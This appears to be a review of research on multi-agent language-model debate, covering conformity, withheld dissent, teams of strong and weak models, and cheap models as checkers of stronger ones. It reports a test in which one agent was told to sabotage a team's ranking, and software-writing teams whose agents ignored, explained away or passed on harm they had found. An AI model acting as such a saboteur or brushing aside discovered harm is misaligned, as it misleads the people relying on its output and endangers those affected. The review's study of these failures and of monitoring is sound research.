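The urn model and the model of Hu and colleagues differ mainly in how much weight each answer gets. Every answer adds one ball to the urn, whereas Hu and colleagues count a convincing response for more than a weak one. This is how they reach their stronger result, that debate beats a vote on the first answers. That result can hold only on average over many questions, because debate cannot improve on a vote that is already right.

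A convincing correct response can still be outweighed by several less convincing wrong ones. Suppose it favours the correct understanding by 10 to 1, while each of four wrong responses favours the same mistake by 3 to 1. The combined odds are 10 to 81, so a listener that started undecided would give the correct understanding only an 11% chance. This calculation treats the four wrong responses as independent evidence, as Hu and colleagues assume. If all four came from one shared misconception, a sensible listener would count them once and give the correct understanding a 77% chance.

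Estornell and Liu (2024) show in *Multi-LLM Debate* that when models have similar capabilities or give similar responses, debate can converge on the majority's answer, even if that answer is a shared misconception.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reconciles the two theorems by applying them to different conditions. Debate is neutral when the agents are interchangeable, and it corrects mistakes when some responses are more informative than others. A correct minority therefore needs the other agents to give right answers more weight than wrong ones. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), belief in the right answer rises on average if agents weight one another's answers by a confidence score that tracks correctness. However, models' stated confidence often tracks correctness poorly.

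Choi and colleagues ran experiments that mostly fit their theorem. They used teams of five copies of one model and averaged the results over seven tests. A vote on the first answers scored 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B and 72.4% with Llama-3.1-8B, while the best of nine versions of debate scored 73.8% and 69.9%. The accuracy of individual agents usually changed little from round to round. On formal logic, though, the accuracy of Qwen agents fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds, so debate can also make agents less accurate.

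The researchers also used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers. This raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds of debate from 70.8% to 82.9%, six points above the vote. No real system has the answer key, but the result shows how much accuracy a group could gain if its agents kept their right answers.

The theorem of Choi and colleagues does not apply to each member of a mixed team individually. Suppose 9 of a stronger model's 10 balls stand for the right answer, and 3 of a weaker model's 10 do. After one round, the stronger model's expected belief in the right answer falls from 90% to 85%, and the weaker one's rises from 30% to 35%. The average stays at 60%, but the stronger model gets worse because it gives the weaker model's answer as much weight as its own.

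### A threshold for withholding

Mansuri and colleagues add the possibility that agents hide their disagreement. In their model, each agent has a private answer and a public one, and both are simply right or wrong. A round goes as follows:

1. The agent reads other agents' latest public answers and finds the majority among them.
2. If the majority disagrees with its private answer, the agent states the majority's answer with probability *c*, the withholding rate. It then adopts that answer privately as well with probability *a*, the internalization rate.
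3. Otherwise the agent states its own answer and may reconsider. The chance of this is *ρ* times the share of visible answers that differ from its own. An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability *r*.

The table shows what happens in one round, at two withholding rates, to 100 agents with the right answer in a very large group where almost everyone else is wrong. In both cases, *ρ* = 1, *r* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5.

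| | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right agents that speak up | 70 | 30 |
| Of these, still right afterwards | 56 | 24 |
| Right agents that withhold | 30 | 70 |
| Of these, still right in private | 15 | 35 |
| Wrong agents won over by those that spoke up | 56 | 24 |
| Right agents after the round | 127 | 83 |

Each voiced right answer wins an average of *ρr* = 0.8 converts, and the agent that voiced it abandons it with probability *ρ*(1 − *r*) = 0.2. The difference is the net correction rate, *γ* = *ρ*(2*r* − 1), which here is 0.6. In general, each round multiplies the number of right agents by

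1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The minority grows if the gain from speaking up, (1 − *c*)*γ*, exceeds the loss from internalization, *ca*. This is the case when *c* is below a critical rate,

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*),

which is about 0.55 in the example. The growth factors of 1.27 and 0.83 are approximate, because agents respond to the previous round's statements. Allowing for that delay gives about 1.18 and 0.87, and the threshold stays the same.

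If *r* is one half, reconsidering is as likely to lead to the wrong answer as to the right one, so *γ* and the threshold are both zero. A small right minority then cannot grow, however openly its members speak. As in the two theorems, the outcome depends on whether reconsidering favors the right answer. The model also shows that even a group with a positive *γ* can fail if too many agents withhold. Above the threshold, a group can end up right only if enough of its members start out right. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) uses a separate model to predict a similar threshold, beyond which conformity turns the biases of individual LLMs into a shared one.

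The formula for *c*\* applies when each agent sees at least three others. If each sees only one, that one answer counts as the majority, whether it is right or wrong. Conformity then spreads right answers as well as wrong ones, and its gains and losses cancel, so the correct minority grows at any withholding rate below 1 as long as *γ* is positive. The threshold therefore doesn't apply when a weaker model debates one stronger model.

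The model gives all agents the same rates, so it does not yet represent differences in ability. To represent a mixed team, it would need the weaker model's rates for withholding and abandoning a right answer, and the stronger models' rate for adopting one. If stronger models were half as likely to adopt a weaker model's answer, the 56 converts in the first column would become 28, and the minority would shrink to 99 even at the lower withholding rate.

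### Tests on nine models

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model on hiring panels of five copies of one language model. The shared briefing listed three good findings about the weaker candidate and one about the stronger. Each panelist also had private findings, but only informed panelists had enough of them to see that the stronger candidate was ahead, by five findings to four. The number of informed panelists varied from none to three. In each of three rounds, panelists named a candidate and could share one private finding. In a separate query, panelists gave an answer that the others would not see.

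The teams ran under three conditions: they were told to answer honestly even when everyone else disagreed, given no extra instruction, or told to value cohesion. Withholding rose from the first condition to the third. Across the nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the further a team's withholding rate was above its own threshold, the less discussion improved on the initial vote.

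The same pattern appeared on two of three existing question sets, HiddenBench and the medical set MedEInst. On the third, MuSiQue, where the answer combines facts from several documents, the relation was unclear. Net correction was always negative, so the threshold was zero, yet discussion still produced a small gain. Withholding was lowest on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out a wrong option, and highest on MedEInst, where most private clues are neutral. Models therefore seem to dissent more readily when they have a strong reason to offer.

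To check that withholding itself reduces the gain, the researchers replaced four models' public answers. The gain almost disappeared when every agent had to state the visible majority's answer. When every agent's private answer was made public instead, the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models' public and private answers were already much the same.

The threshold ranks teams better than it predicts which ones will recover. Teams that started with a wrong majority recovered more often than the model predicted, because private findings reached the group and the model does not account for evidence. Dissent also did not reliably prompt reconsideration. GPT-4o-mini changed its private answers whether or not anyone disagreed, so the measured *γ* describes how answers changed rather than the effect of dissent.

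The term "withholding" is also partly misleading, because the study counts every case where an agent privately disagreed with the visible majority and then stated the majority's answer, even if new evidence had persuaded it. This matters for the study's most surprising result. When the researchers switched off or reduced step-by-step reasoning in six models, the gain from discussion increased in all six. Withholding did not change consistently, but internalization fell or stayed the same, and net correction rose.

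Mansuri and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes agents adopt the majority's answer privately and resist a minority's. They also found that reasoning models tend to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence against it. On the hiring panel, this selective sharing could mislead even an agent that counts the findings correctly. Suppose one panelist is informed and the other four each share their one finding in favour of the weaker candidate. The informed panelist now sees eight findings for the weaker candidate and five for the stronger, so it has good reason to switch to the wrong answer. If the four had each shared a finding for the stronger candidate instead, it would see nine for the stronger and four for the weaker.

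GPT-4o-mini was worse than the reasoning models at using evidence once it was shared, but its teams more often shared enough of it and gained more from discussion. A weaker model can therefore help a group by sharing what it knows, even if it draws the wrong conclusion itself. Each of these teams consisted of copies of a single model, so nobody has yet tested this in a mixed team.

### What remains after an agent gives in

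Asking in private is one way to find out whether an agent has really changed its answer. *Silent Dissent* reports another, which examines the model's internal activity. One of its questions asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out the unstated linking fact, "Spain". Four open models first answered such questions alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answered again. (The models rarely gave in on capitals, so most of the evidence comes from harder questions about birthplaces and universities.)

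The researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is ready to output. They counted how often the linking fact was among the top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place. They repeated the test with the model's earlier answer hidden.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Linking fact in those that gave in, answer visible | Linking fact in those that gave in, answer hidden |
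|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 85 points | 43 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 22 points | 29 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 24 points | 37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 3 points | 25 points |

Three of the four models often still represented the linking fact, "Spain", while answering "Rome" when their earlier answer was visible, and all four did when it was hidden. With that answer hidden, they must have worked out the linking fact again from the question, so its presence does not show that a model has retained its old answer. A low reading for the linking fact does not prove that a model was persuaded, either. When a coordinator simply told the models which answer to report, the linking fact nearly vanished in three of them.

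In the Qwen models, pushing internal activity towards the linking fact returned 41% of the smaller model's agents that had given in, and 19% of the larger one's, to their original, correct answer. Pushing towards an unrelated place did this for 8% and 9%, respectively. Neither push had a clear effect on Gemma or Llama. In the first round of free debates, counting agents' internally represented answers as votes was slightly less accurate than counting their stated answers for every model.

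Hiding the earlier answer raised the smaller Qwen's rate of giving in from 8% to 89%, though Llama gave in less often. The results for three of the four models fit Batra and colleagues' finding that models give extra weight to their own earlier answers. This effect may also explain some of the apparent changes of mind in Mansuri and colleagues' results on internalization. Some may have occurred only because the public prompt on their hiring panels repeated the agent's previous recommendation and the private one did not.

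Peers were also more persuasive when they disputed the linking fact than when they accepted it and disputed only the last step. The larger Qwen gave in to 49% of attacks on the linking fact and 6% of attacks on the last step, and Gemma gave in to 52% and 24%. If this carries over to real debates, a stronger model that starts from a wrong premise is harder to resist than one that makes an error only in the last step. However, these peers repeated one scripted sentence, and the test used only facts that the models had learned well, which were 3–9% of the full set.

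### Does one ally help?

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same obviously wrong answer. People went along with the actors in about 32% of trials. When one actor gave the right answer, the rate dropped to about 5.5%.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar test on 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered questions alone. For the questions it got right, it then saw answers, without reasons, from seven scripted peers. When all seven gave the same wrong answer, models adopted it 13.3% of the time. When one of the seven gave the right answer instead, models adopted the wrong answer 14.1% of the time, which on average was not a significant difference.

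Larger models did benefit a little. The next table shows how often models of each size adopted the wrong answer as the number of allies grew.

| Model size | No ally | 1 ally | 2 allies | 3 allies | 4 allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
| 7 to 14 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 billion or more | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

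Small and medium models mostly gave up the wrong answer once the right one had nearly as much support, whereas breaking the unanimity was enough for people in Asch's experiment. Without an ally, step-by-step reasoning halved the models' conformity rate from 13.3% to 6.7%, but adding one ally still made no significant difference (6.0%).

The absolute rates depend heavily on the set-up. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers when faced with six wrong peers, but here it adopted the wrong answer of seven peers at most 16.9% of the time. The comparison with and without an ally is more informative than either figure alone, though it tests only whether a model that is right keeps its answer. An ally might still help persuade models that start out wrong, especially if it gives reasons.

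A correct ally can make a model more likely to adopt a wrong answer if the ally is labelled as a member of another group. Soffer and colleagues assigned peers to groups, such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green", or AI and human. When the wrong majority belonged to the tested model's own group, models adopted its answer 16.7% of the time. Adding a correct ally from the other group raised this to 21.4%. When the wrong majority belonged to the other group, adding a correct ally from the model's own group lowered the rate from 7.6% to 5.2%. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these effects, but not the benefit of an ally from the model's own group.

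Credentials had a larger effect. When the prompt described the wrong majority as having passed safety training or an audit, conformity rose from 13.3% to 23.5%. Adding a correct ally described as lacking that credential raised conformity further, to 35.8%, while adding one with the credential made no significant difference. These labels concerned safety, not accuracy. A label such as "small model" might discredit a correct weaker ally in the same way, but Soffer and colleagues did not test one.

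## Do teams that mix strong and weak models beat their strongest member?

Mixed teams usually don't beat their strongest member, but published results seem to conflict because researchers compare teams against different baselines. A mixed team can easily beat its average member. Beating its strongest member is harder, and matching its coverage, the share of questions that at least one member gets right, is harder still.

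### Losses of 6% to 41%, compared with what?

Pappu and colleagues built a different team of four models for each of five benchmarks and gave each team 100 questions to discuss and vote on. The table shows accuracy in per cent. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, SimpleQA has short factual questions, Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many fields, and MATH-500 has competition mathematics problems.

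| Benchmark | Members alone | Team | Team that knows the expert | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5 86.5, o3-mini 80.0, GPT-4o 73.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku 69.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | o4-mini 78.0, Claude Opus 4 76.0, Claude Haiku 4.5 61.5, GPT-4o 53.5 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | Claude Opus 4.5 52.0, GPT-4o 35.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 33.5, Claude Opus 4 32.5 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
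| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5 29.0, Claude Opus 4 15.0, o4-mini 14.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4o-mini 73.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku 59.5, Claude 3 Haiku 37.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo 33.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fall 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, even when they know who the expert is. But they calculated these figures from teams that did not know. They also defined the "best member" as whichever model was right on each question, so the baseline is the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the team score of 28.0 is 41.1% below the baseline of 47.5.

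The same teams scored 0.5 to 2 points below their strongest member on four benchmarks, which could easily be chance with 100 questions, and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. Pappu and colleagues also tried standard debate and a format that let agents sit out a round. Neither beat the strongest member by more than two points on any benchmark.

Discussion did help the teams follow their strongest member. On Humanity's Last Exam, a vote on the models' independent answers scored 14%, half the team's score after discussion. The three weaker models had probably moved towards GPT-5's answers, but a team cannot beat its strongest member by only following it.

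The teams had many chances to beat their strongest member. The strongest member was wrong and at least one weaker member was right on about 5% of the questions in MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, 10% in SimpleQA, 11% in GPQA Diamond and 18% in Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA Diamond, a weaker member had the right answer to about half of the questions that o4-mini missed. The teams either lost most of these right answers or lost about as many of the strongest member's right answers as they gained from weaker members.

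### Finding the expert and using it

Pappu and colleagues divide a team's shortfall relative to its expert into two parts. The identification gap is how much the team improves when it learns who the expert is. The leveraging gap is how far it still falls short with that knowledge. They conclude that teams' main problem is using expertise rather than identifying it.

The best evidence that a team can do worse than its strongest member comes from ranking tasks. In NASA Moon Survival, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness to a crew stranded on the Moon, and the error is the total distance between the items' positions in the team's ranking and in NASA's. In one team of four agents, only one had NASA's reasoning. Working alone, that agent had an error of about 15, but the team's error was 25.1. When the team knew who the expert was, the error was 25.4, so identifying the expert did not help.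 A team in which all four agents had NASA's reasoning scored 16.2, so discussion by itself does little harm.

On the question benchmarks, identifying the expert matters more. Knowing which member was the expert closed 7 of the 12.8 points between the team's score and coverage on GPQA Diamond, 9 of 11.3 on SimpleQA, 12 of 16 on MATH-500 and 8 of 19.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, but none of the gap on MMLU-Pro. With this help, three of the teams beat their strongest member by 5 to 8 points.

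No deployed system could get this help, because the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert. For each question, they named a model that had answered correctly, if there was one. The results do show that teams can recover right answers from weaker members when they have a reliable sign of who is right. Even then, the team on Humanity's Last Exam answered incorrectly on roughly a quarter of the questions that at least one member had gotten right.

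In the ranking tasks, the other agents often treated the expert's view as one opinion among several. In one discussion, the expert argued against ranking a portable heater higher, because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent called these points valid but proposed eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three ranking tasks, teams that compromised more had larger errors relative to the expert's (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams that deferred more to the expert had smaller ones. On the third task, neither correlation was statistically significant.

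Compromise is less likely to explain the losses on question benchmarks, because a team can't choose a point halfway between options B and D the way it can put a heater halfway between two proposed positions.

Larger teams also fell further behind the expert. Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents and found correlations of 0.32 to 0.59 between team size and shortfall. Each team had only one expert, though, so this shows the effect of adding less informed members, not of size in general.

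### The price of listening to a lone dissenter

Compromise may also protect a team from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member of each team the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result, the teams' rankings became only slightly worse. The researchers suggest that compromise dilutes a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's.

If so, a rule that gives lone dissenters more influence would help both experts and saboteurs. The experiment did not measure this trade-off, because no team had both an expert and a saboteur, and each condition had only three runs. Dissenters who are honestly mistaken would also gain influence. In the pairs of models counted earlier, cases where only the stronger model was right were 2 to 26 times as common as cases where only the weaker one was, so most dissent from the weaker model is an honest mistake.

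### Gains over the average member

The best-known evidence for mixing models comes from *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025). Its method, Heter-MAD, takes an existing debate procedure and randomly picks GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B to write each response. Across nine benchmarks and four debate procedures, mixing raised average accuracy by 2.7% to 8.2% relative to the average of an all-GPT-4o-mini team and an all-Llama team, rather than the better of the two.

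Compared with the GPT-4o-mini team, which was better overall, the mixed team gained 2.4, 2.3 and 0.3 percentage points under three procedures and lost 1.7 under the fourth. *PACE* (2026) rechecked the published figures and also found that the gain over the better model depends on the procedure.

The better model also differs between benchmarks. The next table shows accuracy under the simplest procedure, which had the largest overall gain. The rows are ordered by the gap between the two single-model teams.

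| Benchmark | Better single-model team | Other single-model team | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 81.9 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| AGIEval (school and professional exams) | 64.3 | 62.2 | 70.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.9 | 90.8 | 92.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 68.1 | 63.4 | 75.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.8 | 57.1 | 65.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.9 | 88.3 | 94.6 |
| MMLU | 84.6 | 74.7 | 83.5 |
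| MBPP (programming) | 56.9 | 41.4 | 54.7 |
| MATH | 75.4 | 57.3 | 71.1 |

The mixed team beat the better model's team on four of the five benchmarks where the gap was below 6 points, and on none of the four where it was larger. Nine benchmarks and one pair of models are too few to establish a threshold, but the results suggest that mixing works best when the models are about equally good at the task.

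A single model may do just as well as a mixed team. GPT-4o-mini working alone, when told to think step by step, averaged 77.0% over the nine benchmarks, while the best mixed team averaged 76.7%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the team, because its agents weren't given that instruction, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding it improved mixed debates too.

Later studies support a modest view of mixing. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed teams of small models mostly scored between the worst and the best single-model team. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran a much larger test. They sorted 19 open models into strong, middle and weak tiers and formed 80 teams of three, each with three different models. Average accuracy over two mathematics and two knowledge tests followed the members' strength:

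| Team | After debate | Vote on nine independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Two strong, one weak | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| One strong, two weak | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Three weak | 75.6% | 76.7% |

Replacing one of three strong models with a weak one lowered the average score after debate by 2 points, and replacing two lowered it by more than 6. These averages do not show how often a team beat its own strongest member. Weak and middle-tier teams beat theirs by at least 10 points in 19 combinations of team and task, all on knowledge questions. In those cases, a vote on nine independent answers, three from each member, gained even more, so the teams did not need to debate.

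Some of that gain may not have required mixing either, because the comparison gives the best member only one attempt. The weak model Llama-3.2-3B scored 17% on MMLU with one attempt. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, so many of its responses must have been unusable. A vote on nine of its own answers scored 45%. A fairer test would give the strongest member as many attempts as the mixed team.

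Mixed teams did better on one measure, overturning 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. The 63.7% includes cases where a strong model corrected a majority of weak ones, so it does not show that weak models corrected strong ones.

### Average ability or diversity?

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested mixing models on estimation problems, which ask for quantities that nobody can easily look up, such as how much coffee the participants of a conference drank. They had 15 open models answer 529 problems and measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high counts the same as one ten times too low. They then averaged the models' estimates on this scale in 4,928 mixtures of two to five models.

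The typical mixed team had an error 6.3% lower than the average of its members' single-model teams. But only 4% of mixed teams beat their best member's single-model team, and none was significantly better than a team of the most accurate model. When Fortuna and Bertalanič mixed five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% below the members' average, but still not below that of the best member's team.

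Among mixtures of five models, the team's error had a correlation of 0.98 with the average error of its members, and of only −0.10 with how strongly their errors were correlated. For these models, a team's accuracy depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were, rather than on how much their mistakes differed. Diversity still helped, since without it teams would have done no better than their members' average.

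The result is weak evidence on whether a team could pick out a right answer from a weaker member, because averaging combines answers and never picks one. Suppose the true value is one million, one model says exactly that and four say ten thousand. Their average on this scale is about 25,000, so the right answer improves the team's estimate only slightly. The averages also used first answers, without discussion. The researchers draw no conclusion about debate in mixed teams because a software fault showed many agents the wrong numbers.

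### Who has the final say?

Many systems have one agent write the final answer instead of voting or averaging. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined how six designs for such teams of medical agents treat dissent. The agents play specialists, and a final step combines their views. In one case, a minority in the radiologist's role correctly saw enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the system kept the majority's answer that the ventricles were normal.

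Zhu and colleagues found that the final step suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11% of all audited cases. Each case counts once, however many rounds it lasted, and the total includes cases where all agents agreed or none was right. The figure is therefore not the chance that a correct minority loses. That chance would be about half if a correct minority appeared in 10% of cases, and about a sixth if one appeared in 30%. The rate was much higher in later rounds, at 17–19% of audited steps, probably because cases last that long mainly when disagreement persists.

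An AI auditor classified the cases, so the rates are approximate. Across all ten types of failure, medical experts rejected 48 of 200 failures it had flagged and found 6 it had missed in 200 other cases.

A much more common failure, seen in 28.8% of cases, was trusting an answer because of the role of the agent that gave it. Calling an agent a radiologist in its prompt does not make it better at reading scans, so its role is a poor reason to let it decide the final answer.

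Ability on the task is a better reason, according to *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026). The paper studies teams of agents that use tools over many steps and revise their own instructions and roles between batches of training tasks. One agent, the chair, assigns work and submits the answer. One team had a strong model as web searcher and weak models in all other roles, including the chair. It initially scored 48.3% on GAIA, a set of web research questions, compared with 51.7% for the strong model alone.

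In some versions, agents competed to chair the team. When the strong model won, the team scored 74.2% under one training method and 63.3% under another. With a weak model as chair, no version of this team scored above 62.5%. Making a weak model chair lowered the score on questions about documents, which the weak model could almost never answer alone. The team scored 15.1% after a weak model won the competition, compared with 21.5% for a team trained without competition.

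Once the strong model led the team on GAIA, it worked almost alone, with an average of 1.4 and 1.0 active agents per task, so the success there is not evidence that weak members improve the final answer. Yet it did better than the same model trained alone, which scored 49.2% and 52.5%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that it had learned from its teammates during training, but they ran each training process only once, so part of the difference could be luck.

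The model that is most accurate on its own is not always the best one for a role. In a test about real-world images in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), Claude was less accurate than Pixtral when each worked alone, but a debate among Claude agents was more accurate than one among Pixtral agents. Under a different debate procedure, the Pixtral debate was more accurate. Testing candidates in the role itself is therefore safer than relying on their solo accuracy.

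### When nobody takes responsibility

On long tasks, a right observation can also get lost because no agent acts on it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, and all nine agents were copies of one model.

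With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's software, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. How a model behaves when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

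Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, so they discovered fewer missed patients. When they found the problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models, but it shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is consistent with a lack of responsibility causing most of the gap but doesn't prove it, and the link was weaker on the news task.

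Reviews and group chats did not reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for safety, with permission to change any part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 percentage points. These teams contained no weaker model, so the results show that even equally capable agents leave problems to others. A weaker model with a narrow assignment might do the same, so its right answer could fail to reach the discussion.

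### When adding a weaker model pays

For a vote, a simple calculation shows how good the weaker models have to be. Suppose one strong model and two equally good weak ones vote on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. The weak models improve the result when both are right and the strong one is wrong, and they damage it when both are wrong and the strong one is right. If the strong model's accuracy is *s* and each weak model's is *w*, the vote beats the strong model only when

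(1 − *s*)*w*² > *s*(1 − *w*)².

If a strong model is right 90% of the time, adding two equally accurate weak models and taking a majority vote improves accuracy only if each weak model is right more than 75% of the time. Two weak models at 80% raise the team's accuracy to 92.8%, while two at 70% lower it to 86.8%. These figures assume that the models' errors are independent, but real errors overlap. A designer should therefore use sample questions to count how often the weak models outvote the strong one when it is wrong and how often they do so when it is right.

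A single weaker model cannot outvote a stronger one. It can raise the pair's accuracy only if the stronger model, or whoever decides between them, can recognize the weaker model's correct answers reliably enough to meet the break-even condition described earlier.

A weaker model can also help without giving an answer, by taking over work that slows the stronger model down. Hwang and colleagues tested this on questions about large programs, with a limit of 15 minutes per task. The strong model alone scored 73.1% and the weak one 54.5%. A team in which weak models read the code and the strong model wrote the solution scored 80.5%, before any training as a team. The team ran out of time on 5.4% of tasks, compared with 12.8% for the strong model alone. Timeouts counted as failures, and they fell by 7.4 points, the same amount the score rose, so the time saved may explain the whole gain. With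 a longer limit, the strong model alone might do just as well.

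## Can a cheap model serve as a check on a stronger one?

When a cheap model disagrees with a stronger one, its answer can serve as a vote, a replacement or an alarm. A vote changes the final answer only if enough other members of the group agree. A replacement changes it every time. An alarm marks the stronger model's answer for a closer look. A separate step, such as a second attempt by the stronger model, a calculation or a person's review, then determines whether to change it.

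### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a strong model gives 1,000 answers and 90% of them are right. A cheap checker flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 810 | 40 | 850 |

Only 60 of the 150 flags (40%) are on wrong answers. The checker is six times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one, but there are nine times as many right answers.

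If the team switches to the checker's answer at every flag, it loses all 90 flagged right answers and gains at most 60. Accuracy falls from 90% to 87% even if the checker gives the right answer every time it catches an error, and to 84% if it does so half the time. Trained classifiers that overturn votes face the same problem, as does deleting suspect drafts, which is why deletion needed a precision of 66% to 94% in the experiments of Gong and colleagues.

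Now suppose that the team rechecks the flagged answers instead. The recheck corrects a share *u* of the flagged errors and spoils a share *v* of the flagged right answers. The net gain is 60*u* − 90*v* answers, so rechecking raises accuracy when

*u* > 1.5*v*.

If a recheck of the flagged answers corrects half of the errors and spoils 10% of the right answers, it gains 30 right answers and loses 9, which brings accuracy to 92.1%. The same recheck applied to all 1,000 answers would gain 50 and lose 90, because without flags a recheck raises accuracy only if *u* is more than nine times *v*. The checker is useful because it lowers that ratio to 1.5. The real benefit may be smaller, since flagged answers are probably harder than average and a recheck may spoil more of the right ones.

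The gain also has to justify the extra compute. If a check by the weaker model uses 5% as much compute as one answer from the strong model, and a recheck uses three times as much as one answer, then 1,000 checks and 150 rechecks use as much compute as 500 more answers from the strong model. For a net gain of 21 right answers, that is about 24 answers' worth of compute per right answer gained, which is worthwhile for medical advice but not for quiz questions.

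If a checker gives calibrated scores, the best policy according to *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) is to accept answers with high scores, reject those with low scores and send the rest to a stronger verifier. Scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right, so 90% of answers scored 0.9 are right. But calibration alone is not enough. If 900 of the 1,000 answers were right, a checker that scored them all 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help in choosing which to recheck.

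The simplest checker answers each question itself and flags every answer that differs from the stronger model's. In the earlier example with overlapping errors, it would raise 272 flags, and the stronger model would be wrong in 52 of those cases. The weaker model has the right answer in only 20 of the 52. In the other 32 both models are wrong, so the weaker model's answer is no use as a replacement, but the flag still points to a real error. Rechecking the flagged answers raises accuracy if the rate at which it corrects wrong answers (*u*) is more than 4.2 times the rate at which it spoils right ones (*v*). For discussion to raise accuracy, the stronger model had to yield 11 times as often when the weaker model was right as when it was right itself.

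### How many errors do cheap checkers catch?

A catch rate of 60% may be too hopeful when the model under review is strong. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 models check the answers of 15 models. Nearly all the checkers accepted most right answers, but they rejected a far smaller share of wrong ones as the answering model became more capable. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other mistakes that are easy to spot, while strong models do so less. A designer should therefore measure the catch rate on the strong model's own errors.

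*Hard2Verify* (2025) concludes more optimistically that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks. It had three models check their own solutions to hard mathematics problems step by step, and they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a checker that approved every step would match the share written correctly, so beating that share is weak evidence of checking ability. The models were also checking their own work, so the comparison didn't involve a cheaper model.

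*SLMJury* tested 16 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges of whether other models' solutions were correct. The best, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time, and Phi-4-mini, about a quarter of its size, was right 88.22% of the time. The paper concludes that reliable automated evaluation does not require large proprietary models. However, it tested no large judge on this task, and every judge received the correct answer along with the solution, which makes the task closer to marking with an answer key than to catching a stronger model's mistake. Even with the key, 60–65% of the top three judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer.

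The only comparison with large models was on the quality of conversations, which each judge scored from 1 to 5. The best small judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those of two large models, and Phi-4's had one of 0.21. Across the 16 judges, accuracy at marking answers correlated only moderately (0.61) with agreement with the large models. It correlated more strongly (0.84) with agreement with people's ratings of summaries, a test on which Phi-4 came first.

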